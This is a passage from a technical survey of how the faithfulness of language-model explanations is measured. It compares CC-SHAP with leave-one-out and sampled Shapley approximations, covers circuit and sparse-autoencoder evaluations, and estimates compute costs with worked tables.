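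Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, accept that behavioural tests don't reveal mechanisms, but consider them the most scalable option for models with billions of parameters, as long as the tests have proper statistical baselines.

Other tests intervene inside the model. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses activation patching, which copies internal signals from one run of the model into another, to compare what caused the answer with what caused the explanation. In *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) erase the information in a reasoning step from the model's parameters and check whether its answer changes. These tests address the objection that evaluators never look inside the model, but they don't provide a ground truth either.

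Parcalabescu and Frank also treat similar input contributions as a necessary condition for faithfulness, but there are exceptions. Suppose a model ignores an irrelevant sentence in the question and correctly explains that it did. The sentence contributed nothing to the answer but a good deal to the explanation, so the CC-SHAP score falls even though the explanation is accurate. A low score therefore doesn't always mean that an explanation is unfaithful.

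### Models edited to have a known reason

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, found a partial way around the missing ground truth. They edit a model's knowledge so that they know the reason for its answer. For example, they make two copies of a model that both answer "No" when asked whether Rihanna is a singer. One copy has her as a researcher and the other has her as a lawyer. The explanation that she is a researcher is faithful for the researcher copy, and the explanation that she is a lawyer is not. Zaman and Srivastava give both explanations to that copy and check which one the metric scores higher. They call the share of correct choices the metric's causal diagnosticity:

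D = (pairs in which the faithful explanation scores higher) / (all pairs)

A metric that assigned continuous scores at random would get 0.50.

In the main experiments, the edit adds false facts to the model's prompt. The four tasks are fact checking, analogies between cities and countries, counting the objects in a category, and multi-step reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava tested seven metrics on two models, Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (9 billion). The table gives the diagnosticity of CC-SHAP.

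| Task | Qwen, post-hoc | Gemma, post-hoc | Qwen, chain of thought | Gemma, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact checking | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Analogy | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.94 |
| Object counting | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Multi-step reasoning | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.54 |

The analogy scores are difficult to interpret because the edits probably failed. If an edit works, the model should assign a higher probability to the faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one, but on this task it did so less than half the time. On the other three tasks, CC-SHAP is only slightly better than chance (0.5) at identifying the less faithful of two explanations, averaging 0.52 for post-hoc explanations and 0.54 for chains of thought.

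No other metric did consistently better. The most dependable one measures how much the answer's probability changes when the beginning of the chain of thought is paraphrased. It was significantly above 0.50 in five of its eight measurements, but no metric was significantly above 0.50 on the multi-step questions.

Zaman and Srivastava compared pass/fail and continuous versions of four tests that corrupt the chain of thought, and the continuous version had higher diagnosticity in all 16 comparisons. For the test that replaces the chain of thought with meaningless filler, diagnosticity on fact checking was 0.01 when the test recorded only whether the answer changed, and 0.82 when it recorded the change in the answer's probability. Part of this gap comes from the definition of diagnosticity, which counts a tie as a failure. A test that passed or failed each explanation at random, with equal probability,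 would get 0.25 rather than 0.50, and a test that nearly always gives both explanations the same result gets close to zero. Even so, an auditor can't use a pass/fail proxy to tell which of two failed explanations looks worse.

The experiment is a harsh test of CC-SHAP because both explanations about Rihanna refer to the same words in the question and differ only in a fact the question doesn't mention. A score based on the question's words has little to distinguish them. CC-SHAP may do better when a misleading explanation relies on the wrong words, as the "calm seas" explanation did. The experiment also compares explanations within one model, so it does not test whether average scores rank models correctly. Zaman and Srivastava tested some metrics on models with up to 72 billion parameters and found no consistent trend with size, but left out CC-SHAP because it was too slow.

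An evaluator can run the same test on a proxy. If the proxy has a diagnosticity of 0.65 and CC-SHAP has 0.55, agreement with CC-SHAP is no longer a sensible measure of the proxy's quality.

### Repeatability

Parcalabescu and Frank ran every test three times on 100 questions from ComVE, a common-sense dataset, with seven of their models. CC-SHAP's averages varied very little across the three runs, while the other tests' results varied considerably. The models wrote different explanations in each run, and several of the other tests depend on the exact wording, such as whether the explanation mentions an inserted word. CC-SHAP depends on which input words contributed, and those contributions were almost the same each time.

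Despite this stability, a spread that is small on CC-SHAP's scale of −1 to 1 could still change the order of models with similar scores. The 11 models' average scores for post-hoc explanations on ComVE ranged only from −0.09 to 0.12, and three of the four Llama 2 models were within 0.01 of one another. The evaluator therefore needs to know the reliability of the scores as well as their spread.

The stability may also mean that CC-SHAP scores depend only weakly on the content of an explanation. If a model gives different reasons in two runs and the scores barely differ, CC-SHAP is a poor way to choose between those reasons. The repeated runs don't show whether this happens, because Parcalabescu and Frank report the spread of averages over 100 questions, and scores for single explanations may vary more.

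Perfectly repeatable results can also be meaningless. On every e-SNLI question, GPT-2, an old and weak model, passed the planted-hint test and failed three of the tests that corrupt the chain of thought. It doesn't react to the edits, and an unchanged answer counts as a pass when the evaluator has planted a hint but as a failure when the evaluator has corrupted the reasoning. Running these tests again would produce the same contradictory results.

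### Careful criteria with opposite rankings

Even without noise, reasonable definitions of faithfulness can rank explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin and colleagues call two criteria rank-non-equivalent if there is some model, input and pair of explanations for which this happens, and they prove it for every pair among three common criteria. With f(S) as before for the probability of the answer when only the words in S are visible, and R for the words that an explanation highlights, the criteria are:

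- infidelity = average of (predicted drop − actual drop)² over a set of changes to the input
- sufficiency = f(F) − f(R)
- comprehensiveness = f(F) − f(F without R)

Low infidelity means the attribution correctly predicts how much the probability falls. Low sufficiency means the highlighted words alone preserve the answer, and high comprehensiveness means removing them makes the answer much less likely.

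In the proof's example, scaled here to probabilities, a model takes four words as input and gives its answer a probability of 1. Each explanation highlights the two words with the highest attributions, and infidelity is computed by removing one word at a time.

| | Explanation A | Explanation B | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributions of words 1 to 4 | 0.60, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.15 | |
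| Highlighted words | 1 and 2 | 3 and 4 | |
| Infidelity (low is good) | 0 | 0.07 | A |
| Sufficiency (low is good) | 0.95 | 0.70 | B |
| Comprehensiveness (high is good) | 0.70 | 0.95 | B |

Explanation A exactly predicts the effect of removing each word, so its infidelity is zero. However, words 3 and 4 are largely redundant. Removing either one lowers the probability by at most 0.10, but removing both leaves it at 0.05. Explanation B highlights this pair and therefore does better on sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Those two criteria can also rank explanations differently. An explanation that highlighted words 2 and 3 would have a sufficiency of 0.65 and a comprehensiveness of 0.75, so it would do better than B on sufficiency but worse on comprehensiveness.

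Shanklin and colleagues constructed this example to produce the reversals, so it doesn't indicate how often they happen in practice. It does show that better measurement can't remove all disagreement. The evaluator has to decide what the explanation claims, and Shanklin and colleagues argue that this choice should depend on how people will use the explanation. US law requires lenders to tell rejected credit applicants the main reasons for the decision, and they examine a procedure from Wells Fargo researchers that picks the reasons with the largest Shapley contributions. They conclude that the procedure's mathematical properties don't by themselves justify choosing reasons this way. Similarly, the conditions that Shapley values satisfy don't establish that an auditor using CC-SHAP should look for matching contributions.

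A dispute about planted hints has the same source. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to calling a chain of thought unfaithful whenever it omits a hint that changed the answer. They consider many such explanations merely incomplete, because a short text can't report everything that influenced a large network. In some models, more than half of the flagged chains of thought were faithful by other metrics. An auditor looking for hidden influences may still want to flag every omission, but should then choose a reference that detects omissions.

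### How the evaluator removes words

Basu and Chakraborty measured how much results depend on what replaces the removed tokens, using seven models with up to 8 billion parameters and four English datasets. They kept the fifth of the tokens with the highest attributions, removed the rest, and checked how well the prediction survived. They repeated this with 50 random selections of the same size. The win rate is the share of random selections that the attribution beat, so 50% is chance. They calculated it once deleting the other tokens and once replacing them with passages from other examples.

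For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, attributions taken from the model's attention weights had a win rate of 86.4% under deletion and 42.6% under replacement. For Qwen 2.5, the rate was about 77% under both, so the removal method decides which of the two models looks more faithful. Llama 3.2's 44-point gap was an extreme case. Across 21 comparisons on short texts, the median gap was only 1.7 points, and deletion gave the higher win rate in two thirds of them. On long film reviews, replacement gave the higher rate for most models, so an evaluator can't correct for the removal method by subtracting a constant.

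Some attributions also did worse than the random selections. Under deletion, the win rate was below 50% in 18 of 56 combinations of model, dataset and attribution method, and 14 of these used gradients. Most of the 18 were close to chance, however, and only two were below 40%.

CC-SHAP computes all its contributions from masked inputs, so it may have the same weakness. An evaluator should calculate it with two masking methods on at least a few models before using it as a reference. If the two methods rank the models differently, a proxy can't match both rankings, and a high correlation with one of them is weak evidence that the proxy is valid.

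### Evidence from inside models

Measures of a model's internal components have similar problems. A circuit is a small set of components and connections that researchers believe performs a particular task, such as choosing the name that completes a sentence. To score a circuit's faithfulness, researchers replace the signals on all the other connections and compare the outputs with those of the intact model. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this score can be used to identify the better of two circuits of equal size. On most tasks, the better circuit was defined as the one that more often gave the intact model's answer on new prompts.

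They compared circuits from four automated search methods on four tasks in pretrained language models. When they replaced the excluded signals with signals from other prompts, the worse circuit had the higher faithfulness score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method. The rates were 18.8% to 46.2% with average signals and 37.6% to 44.1% with zeros. Many of the errors were small. With signals from other prompts, the wrongly preferred circuit matched the intact model's answers about one to two percentage points less often, on average, than the better one. The test that determined which circuit was better also replaced signals, so it isn't a pure ground truth.

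Agreement between several scores did not rule out errors. In 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons, three faithfulness scores all ranked the worse circuit higher, although the loss reached five points in only 144 of those cases. An auditor who finds that CC-SHAP and two other tests agree could therefore still be misled, especially if all three depend on the same masked inputs.

Geng and colleagues attribute the errors to the replaced signals, which make the remaining components work under unnatural conditions. To test this, they selected 100 wrongly ranked pairs and, for each pair, tried up to 50 ways of restoring some of the intact model's signals. In 96 pairs, at least one restoration corrected the ranking, both on the prompts used in the search and on new ones. This shows that the replaced signals contribute to the errors, but because only one of up to 50 attempts had to work, it doesn't show how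 easily an evaluator could avoid them.

The other case is sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's internal activations as combinations of a few, hopefully interpretable features. Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so researchers compare autoencoders by proxy metrics. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits six evaluations from the standard test suite. It repeats them with new random seeds, tracks their scores during autoencoder training, and tests three of them on artificial data whose true features are known.

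Two metrics failed badly. Spurious Correlation Removal measures how well an evaluator can remove a bias from a classifier by switching off some of the autoencoder's features. At its usual setting, its score for one autoencoder varied by only about 4% between seeds, but it ranked a perfect autoencoder, built from the true features, below 11 of 35 trained ones. Targeted Probe Perturbation, which checks whether switching off features damages only the intended classifier, had a correlation of −0.03 with true quality at its usual setting. When more features were switched off, both scores fell as training continued, as if training made the autoencoders worse.

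Sparse probing, which tests how accurately a few features can classify texts, did much better. Its correlations with true quality were between 0.48 and 0.87 on tasks involving features that the autoencoders could be expected to learn. Chanin found that a version with 113 datasets instead of 5 was the most reliable, but even this version was poor at separating variants of one design. The metrics' rankings had an average correlation with one another of 0.44 across very different autoencoders and 0.08 across similar ones.

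The perfect autoencoder was a useful control because Chanin knew where it should rank. Evaluators can build similar controls that should score low on CC-SHAP. For example, they can pair an answer with an explanation that the model wrote for a different question, which should lower the score. This check is demanding because such an explanation barely depends on the question, and normalising scales up whatever tiny contributions remain. It also takes fairly little compute, since the answer's attribution stays the same and only the explanation needs new forward passes.

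## Leave-one-out and smaller samples in place of full Shapley values

The simplest way to reduce the computation CC-SHAP needs is to measure each token's contribution to the answer and to the explanation by leave-one-out, masking one token at a time, and then compare the two sets of contributions as before. Whether this changes the score depends on how the tokens interact.

### When leave-one-out equals the Shapley value

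The probability f(S) can be split into pieces. For any group of tokens G, let c(G) be the amount that appears only when every token in G is visible, so that f(S) is f with nothing visible plus the pieces of all groups inside S. Game theorists call these pieces Harsanyi dividends. In terms of them,

φ(i) = Σ c(G) / |G|

LOO(i) = Σ c(G)

where both sums run over the groups that contain token i. The Shapley value divides each piece equally among the group's members. Leave-one-out credits the whole piece to every member, because removing any one of them destroys it. If only single tokens have pieces, the contributions simply add and the two formulas agree. In the sailing example, the only piece that involves more than one token is −0.12, for "sails" and "full" together. Shapley takes half of it from each token, which gives 0.36 and 0.18, while leave-one-out takes all of it from each, which gives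 0.30 and 0.12.

The disagreement is largest when the whole effect comes from an interaction. Here are the two extreme cases with two tokens, A and B.

| | Either token suffices | The answer requires both |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with neither visible | 0 | 0 |
| Probability with only A, or only B | 1 | 0 |
| Probability with both | 1 | 1 |
| c(A) and c(B) | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| c(A, B) | −1 | 1 |
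| Shapley value of each token | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Leave-one-out value of each token | 0 | 1 |

*llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) uses the second case to prove that leave-one-out values need not add up to the model's output. The values in that case sum to 2, but the total to be explained is 1. In the first case they sum to 0, and an evaluator who saw only those values would conclude that neither token mattered.

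Whether contributions add also depends on the scale. Suppose a model gives an answer even odds with no tokens visible, and each of two tokens multiplies the odds by 9. The probability rises from 0.50 to 0.90 with one token and 0.99 with both. On the log-odds scale the contributions add exactly, so leave-one-out equals the Shapley value. On the probability scale, each token has a Shapley value of 0.24 but a leave-one-out value of only 0.09, because the other token alone already raises the probability to 0.90. Log odds are therefore the safer scale for leave-one-out when a model is very confident, although they don't help when two tokens carry the same information.

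### What this does to the consistency score

When the question contains only A and B and the answer requires both, normalising turns the leave-one-out values of 1 and 1 into 1/2 and 1/2, the same ratios as the Shapley values. When either token is enough, the ratios are 0/0 and the score is undefined.

A third token makes the errors visible. Suppose A or B alone raises the answer's probability by 0.6, having both adds nothing more, and a minor token C independently adds 0.1. For A, B and C, the answer's Shapley values are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, and its leave-one-out values are 0, 0 and 0.1. Suppose we also compare two explanations in which the tokens' contributions simply add, so each explanation's Shapley values equal its leave-one-out values.

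| Explanation | Contributions of A, B, C | Score with Shapley values | Score with leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the same words as the answer | 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| Relies only on C | 0, 0, 0.1 | 0.23 | 1.00 |

Leave-one-out reverses the ranking of the two explanations. The opposite error, giving too much credit to tokens that are needed together, is milder. If A and B add 0.6 only when both are present, and C adds 0.3 independently, the Shapley values are 0.3 each and the leave-one-out values are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3. An explanation that gives all three tokens equal contributions scores 1.00 with Shapley and 0.96 with leave-one-out. In general, if the answer requires k tokens together and the other tokens' contributions are additive, an explanation that matches the Shapley values exactly can score as low as 2√k/(k + 1) with leave-one-out, which is 0.94 for two tokens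 and 0.57 for ten.

Real models rarely produce exact zeros, so an evaluator is more likely to get a meaningless score than an error message. If the leave-one-out values for A and B are 0.002 and −0.001, normalising turns them into 0.67 and −0.33, and the cosine with an explanation that uses both equally is 0.32. Values of −0.002 and 0.001 would give −0.32. Dropping such examples biases the average, because they are the ones where the model had redundant evidence, and scoring them as zero treats redundancy as inconsistency.

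One extra forward pass, with every token masked, detects much of the problem. If the tokens' contributions are additive, the leave-one-out values sum to the probability with every token visible minus the probability with every token masked. In the sailing example, they sum to 0.48 instead of 0.60, so 20% of the effect is missing. A large shortfall is a sign of redundancy, but a small one is weaker evidence that the contributions are additive, because redundancy among some tokens can cancel out with a joint requirement among others.

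### How many passes the swap saves

Leave-one-out takes p + 1 forward passes for p tokens, and CC-SHAP as published takes 2p + 1. For a 100-token question, switching to leave-one-out reduces the number of passes from 201 to 101, or by about half. The much larger savings often associated with leave-one-out are relative to exact Shapley values.

With 2p passes, an evaluator can do much better than leave-one-out. The evaluator reveals the tokens one at a time in any order, records how much each one raises the probability, then repeats this in reverse order and averages the two results. In the order "sails", "full", "today", the tokens add 0.42, 0.12 and 0.06. In reverse order, "sails" adds 0.30, "full" adds 0.24 and "today" adds 0.06. The averages are 0.36, 0.18 and 0.06, which are the exact Shapley values.

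This works because, in any pair of tokens, each comes second in exactly one of the two orders and so receives half of their joint piece. The procedure is exact whenever tokens interact only in pairs, including both of the extreme cases above, but it fails for larger groups. If the answer requires three tokens, the one in the middle of the order gets nothing and the other two get 1/2 each, whereas Shapley values give each token 1/3. Averaging over more orders reduces that error. Parcalabescu and Frank describe their 2p + 1 subsets only as a random sample, so their published score may not be exact for pairwise interactions.

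CC-SHAP computes a separate list of contributions for every token of the explanation, but these lists can all be computed from the same passes. A language model computes a probability for the next token at every position in a text, so the evaluator can append the finished explanation to each masked question and read off the probabilities of all the explanation's tokens at once. This technique is called teacher forcing. *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (2024) applies CC-SHAP to models that read images and keeps the same step of averaging over output tokens.

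The documentation of SHAP, the software library that grew out of Lundberg and Lee's work, describes a scoring class that takes masked inputs and a target sentence and returns log odds for the sentence's tokens. SHAP's *Custom text generation and debugging biased outputs* measures how the word for a country's inhabitants affects the token "vodka" in the sentence "They love their vodka!" *Text to Text Explanation* applies SHAP to a summarisation model and also takes the log odds from the model's decoder.

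Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculate the compute required for vision-language models in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*. With L input tokens and T output tokens, scoring the whole output multiplies the length of each pass by (L + T)/L and leaves the number of passes unchanged. Each pass grows by a few percent when the input is a long series of image tokens and the answer is short, but a 100-token explanation of a 100-token question doubles the length of each pass.

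For post-hoc explanations, the evaluator can also score the answer and the explanation in a single pass by joining the question, answer, request for an explanation and explanation into one text. This works because a left-to-right model computes the answer's probability only from the text before it, but the evaluator has to mask the same question tokens for both scores. The table gives the compute needed for a model with 8 billion parameters, ignoring the few tokens of the answer and the request.

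| Procedure | Forward passes | Operations (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2p + 1 subsets, with new passes for every explanation token | about 20,300 | about 48,000 |
| 2p + 1 subsets, answer and explanation scored separately | 402 | 960 |
| 2p + 1 subsets, scored together | 201 | 640 |
| Leave-one-out, scored separately | 202 | 480 |
| Leave-one-out, scored together | 101 | 320 |

Scoring both outputs together saves a third of the computation while still computing Shapley values. Scoring the explanation as one unit, with a single list of contributions, would save almost nothing more and would change the metric, because tokens that hardly depend on the question would no longer count as much as the rest.

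Parcalabescu and Frank report a running time of about four minutes per example but don't break it down. Over 402 passes, that averages 0.6 seconds per pass. Even for the largest models they tested, with 40 billion parameters, a pass over 200 tokens takes 16 trillion operations, which implies about 27 trillion operations per second. Data-centre GPUs of the period could do more than 100 trillion. Much of the time probably went on something other than arithmetic, such as generating the explanation or running the masked inputs in small batches. Their chain-of-thought paraphrasing test took three minutes per example, mainly because a helper model had to write the paraphrase. Switching to leave-one-out would therefore halve the passes but might not halve the running time, and larger batches could save more time.

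### Evidence on leave-one-out

Naudot and colleagues compared leave-one-out with Shapley values on a language model. They gave OpenAI's 4.1-mini model lists of 4 to 10 symptoms and asked for the most likely disease. Both methods scored the individual symptoms. To value a subset of symptoms, they used a separate text-embedding model to measure how similar the answer to that subset was to the answer to the full list. The language model sampled its answers at random, so the same subset could produce different answers on different runs.

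The paper's reference method calculates exact Shapley values but calls the model again every time a subset recurs. One variant stores the model's output for each subset and reuses it. Another computes Shapley values within a sliding window of three neighbouring symptoms, keeping everything outside the window visible, and averages over windows. Leave-one-out needs the fewest calls. By the paper's formulas, 10 symptoms take about 10,240 model calls with the reference method, 1,024 with stored outputs, 64 with the window and 11 with leave-one-out.

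The variant with stored answers had the most stable cosine similarity to the reference as the number of symptoms changed. The similarity for leave-one-out fluctuated noticeably, and the window fell in between. Naudot and colleagues conclude that a smaller window does not make the approximation proportionally worse, so the compromise may be worthwhile. They plot the similarities without giving the values, though, and cosine similarity is a lenient measure for lists of mostly positive numbers. If the true values for four symptoms were 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, a list that weighted them all equally would still have a cosine similarity of 0.91.

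The window also only partly fixes the redundancy problem. If two neighbouring tokens are each sufficient, a window that contains both gives each of them 1/2, but a window that contains only one gives it 0, and the average falls in between. If the redundant tokens are further apart than the window is wide, both still get 0. This may well happen in a long question where each of two sentences reveals the answer.

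Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, test leave-one-out on longer texts. Their method, AttriCoT, divides a question and the model's reasoning into units such as sentences. It removes each unit once, measures how much less probable every later unit becomes, and fits a linear model to the results. A second version also removes randomly chosen pairs of units, which doubles the number of passes. They compare both versions with Thought Anchors, an earlier method that also masks one sentence at a time but measures the change in the model's whole distribution over next tokens.

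A method's score is the area under the curve of the drop in log probability as its highest-ranked units are removed, up to 20% of the total. A larger area means the method found units that mattered more. The table shows results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and its Thought Anchors column gives the better of two variants.

| Model | Leave-one-out | With added pairs | Thought Anchors |
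|---|---|---|---|
| DS-Llama-8B | 231.0 | 232.4 | 195.6 |
| DS-Qwen-14B | 216.7 | 218.6 | 181.8 |
| DS-Qwen3-8B | 138.6 | 139.7 | 123.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 166.6 | 168.0 | 161.3 |

Leave-one-out beat Thought Anchors in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. Both methods use the same number of passes and remove the same units, so the result compares two ways to measure the effect of a removal. The comparison also favours AttriCoT, which fits the same drop in log probability that the test measures. The comparison does not show how close either method comes to Shapley values.

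The added pairs are more relevant, because removing two units at once can expose redundancy. They improved the result in 18 of the 20 combinations, but never by more than about 1%. The test was unlikely to detect redundancy, so these small gains are only weak evidence that it hardly matters in chains of thought. A text with 100 units has 4,950 pairs, and the second version tries 100 of them, so any particular redundant pair has about a 2% chance of being selected. Removing pairs would also miss a fact repeated in three or more units. A linear model can't represent an interaction, although it can give both members of a redundant pair some credit if the sample includes that pair.

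### Evidence on smaller samples and trained explainers

The alternative to leave-one-out is to estimate Shapley values from fewer subsets. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues tested this with KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's version of LIME that recovers Shapley values. They scored how much Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, relies on the text of a question instead of the image on two datasets, POPE and VLind-Bench-LP. The table shows correlations with the scores from 1,500 masked inputs, on 64 and 84 examples.

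| Method | Passes of the model | Seconds per example | Correlation, POPE | Correlation, VLind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 1,500 | 23.37 | reference | reference |
| KernelSHAP | 850 | 13.42 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| KernelSHAP | 200 | 3.30 | 0.994 | 0.996 |
| Trained explainer | 2 | 0.13 | 0.989 | 0.991 |

Cutting the sample by 87% barely changed which outputs scored high or low. This is encouraging for output-level agreement, but it doesn't transfer directly to CC-SHAP. The score used by Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues averages the contributions of all the words and of all the image regions, so errors on individual parts largely cancel out, whereas CC-SHAP compares lists of contributions part by part. They also grouped the image into about 16 regions, so 200 masked inputs probably amounted to several per part. CC-SHAP uses only about two per token, which is already at the small end of the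 range, so there is little left to cut and its own sampling error may be substantial.

The last row of the table shows a different way to save time. FastSHAP trains a second network to predict a classifier's Shapley values in a single pass. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues adapted it to models that generate text from images and called the result Seq2SHAP. Its second network reads the large model's internal activations and predicts one value for each part of the input. They report that Seq2SHAP is 187 times faster than KernelSHAP with 1,500 masked inputs.

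That figure excludes training, which used more than 9,000 examples, each with 512 masked versions, and so required at least 4.6 million passes of the large model. The explainer saves 198 passes per example compared with KernelSHAP at 200 passes, so it reduces the total number of passes only after about 23,000 examples. It also works for only one model. An auditor comparing ten models must train ten explainers, and each may have its own systematic error, which could change the models' order. A trained explainer is therefore better suited to monitoring a single model for a long time than to ranking several models once.

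*SIM-Shapley* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of subsets by updating the estimate in small batches and stopping when it settles. For explanations of single predictions on four datasets, it took between about a third and 85% less time than KernelSHAP, and its values correlated with KernelSHAP's at 0.91 to 0.98. The models were conventional ones for tabular data, such as predictors of bike rentals and credit risk. Even when values correlate highly across all features, the methods can disagree about the most important ones. On hospital records, the more stable version of SIM-Shapley shared only six of its top ten features with KernelSHAP, though noise in either method could account for some of that difference.

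For language models that read tables, *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* reduces the number of model calls by averaging over only four random orders of the features. It counts 440 calls for a loan application with 21 features, against 2,205 for KernelSHAP, a fivefold reduction. Both counts are debatable. The paper also states that SHAP uses about two masked inputs per feature for each order, which would raise the 440 to 840 and make the reduction only 2.6-fold. The KernelSHAP count assumes that the number of masked inputs grows with the square of the number of features, whereas Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues choose how many to run. Neither count measures accuracy, and four orders can leave considerable noise in the values for a single application.

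### Could redundancy change the order of models?

None of these studies ranks language models by a faithfulness score computed both ways. Naudot and colleagues used one model, and Wei and colleagues compared attribution methods within each of their four. The loan study used a single estimator for all its models. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues scored nine models but tested the estimates that need less computation on only one. They also decline to rank the nine by average score, because the scale of the score depends on each model's own text-only predictions.

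Leave-one-out may be biased against stronger models, though this is a conjecture. A weak model may recognise the right answer from one keyword, while a strong model may be able to infer it from any of several clues. Removing one clue then has almost no effect on the strong model, so its leave-one-out list consists mostly of minor words and noise. In the three-token example, the explanation that relied on the same words as the answer scored 1.00 with Shapley values and 0.23 with leave-one-out. Suppose a weaker model recognises only A, so that its answer has contributions of 0.6, 0 and 0.1, and its explanation has 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. If these contributions simply add, both methods give a score of 0.90. Leave-one-out would then rank the weaker model above the stronger one, reversing the Shapley ranking.

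This may not happen on a large scale. Some questions contain clues that are redundant for every model, so the bias would affect all models and leave their ranking unchanged. Strong models might also combine clues more often, which leads to the milder error. But if the conjecture is right, an auditor using leave-one-out could conclude that explanations become less faithful as models improve when only the proxy's scores had changed. Parcalabescu and Frank found no clear relation between size and self-consistency in models with 7 to 40 billion parameters, so a strong downward trend under leave-one-out would be suspicious.

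Testing this conjecture would require at least ten models of varied ability, with both methods applied to the same answers and explanations. The reference should use more than 2p + 1 subsets, so that its noise doesn't obscure the comparison. Eight random orders and their reverses would take about 1,600 passes for a 100-token question. For each model, the evaluator would calculate the average difference between the leave-one-out score and the reference score, and the average shortfall of the leave-one-out values from the total effect of the input. If the conjecture is right, stronger models will have larger shortfalls, and their leave-one-out scores will fall further below the reference.

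The evaluator could then add a second sufficient clue to each question, such as a paraphrase of the key fact. If redundancy is the cause, the gap between the two scores should widen, especially in the models that can use either clue. With 200 questions, the first part of the experiment would take about 10¹⁸ operations for a model with 8 billion parameters, or roughly three hours on hardware that sustains 100 trillion operations per second.

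## Caching, grouping and smaller stand-in models

The cost of leave-one-out depends on how many parts the evaluator removes, how much text each forward pass processes, and how large the model is. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, reduce all three. They study questions that a model answers from a supplied document, and they remove whole sentences or paragraphs instead of single tokens. A part's score is the fall in the log probability of the model's response when that part is missing. With N parts of T tokens each and a model of P parameters, exact leave-one-out takes N passes over the remaining N − 1 parts:

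operations = 2 × P × T × N × (N − 1)

The formula ignores the question and the response, which are short compared with the document.

### Reusing earlier computation

A left-to-right model processes each token using only the text before it. If the evaluator removes sentence 30 of 50, the model's intermediate results for the first 29 sentences don't change, so the evaluator can store them once and reuse them, which is called key-value caching. On average, about half the document comes before the removed sentence, so caching should save about half the computation without changing the scores. In practice, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel measured a speedup of 1.6, and rounding errors changed the scores slightly but hardly affected which sentences stood out as influential.

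CC-SHAP benefits less from caching. Its randomly masked inputs usually differ within the first few tokens, which leaves almost nothing to reuse. Caching helps more with the two-order estimate of Shapley values, because the evaluator can choose the order. If the evaluator reveals the tokens from left to right and then from right to left, each masked input shares its beginning with the previous one. The model must still process the explanation again in every pass, since it comes after the question. If the question and explanation are 100 tokens each, a pass processes about 150 tokens on average instead of 200, so caching saves about a quarter of the computation.

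### Removing paragraphs before sentences

An evaluator who wants sentence scores can first remove each paragraph in turn, keep the few whose removal matters most, and then score only the sentences in those. Suppose a document has 50 sentences in ten equal paragraphs. Exact leave-one-out takes 50 passes over 49 sentences each, or 2,450 sentence readings. Removing each paragraph takes ten passes over 45 sentences each. If the evaluator keeps two paragraphs, scoring their ten sentences takes ten more passes over nine sentences each. The total is 540 readings, about 4.5 times fewer.

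This works if the effect of removing a paragraph is close to the sum of the effects of removing each of its sentences. For Llama 3.1 70B, the two had a Pearson correlation of 0.97 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs. They would differ if a paragraph contained equivalent sentences, so the high correlation suggests that such repetition was rare. However, the few paragraphs with large effects probably dominate the correlation.

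When two paragraphs both contain the answer, the evaluator may discard both. If it keeps only one, that paragraph's key sentence receives a high score that it would not have in the full document. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel recommend removing duplicated text before any leave-one-out attribution.

### Scoring with a smaller model

Replacing the large model with a smaller stand-in saves the most computation. The evaluator gives the stand-in the document, the question and the large model's response, then records the probability the stand-in assigns to that response when each part is missing. The stand-in generates no text of its own. If the large model has P parameters and the stand-in has P′, computation falls by a factor of P/P′. Going from 70 billion parameters to 8 billion reduces it by a factor of 8.75, or 17.5 with caching (14 at the measured caching speed).

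The evaluator can also use the stand-in only to discard parts, then rescore the rest with the large model. In the 50-sentence document, the 8-billion-parameter model's passes take as much compute as 280 sentence readings by the large model. If ten sentences remain, rescoring them adds 90 readings, for a total of 370.

The table gives the general formulas and the theoretical speedups for this document. H is the number of sentences per paragraph, β the fraction of paragraphs kept, and α the fraction of sentences kept for rescoring.

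| Technique | Operations | Speedup in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact leave-one-out | 2PTN(N − 1) | 1 |
| Caching | PTN(N − 1) | 2 |
| Paragraphs before sentences | 2PTN[(β² + 1/H)N − β − 1] | 4.5 |
| Stand-in discards, large model rescores | 2PTN[(α² + P′/P)N − α − P′/P] | 6.6 |
| Stand-in alone | 2P′TN(N − 1) | 8.75 |
| Stand-in with caching | P′TN(N − 1) | 17.5 |
| Stand-in with caching, paragraphs first | P′TN[(β² + 1/H)N − β − 1] | 79 |

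The speedups multiply when the evaluator combines techniques. Even so, a speedup of more than 300 times in this example would require a stand-in model with about 2 billion parameters or fewer.

### What the savings cost in accuracy

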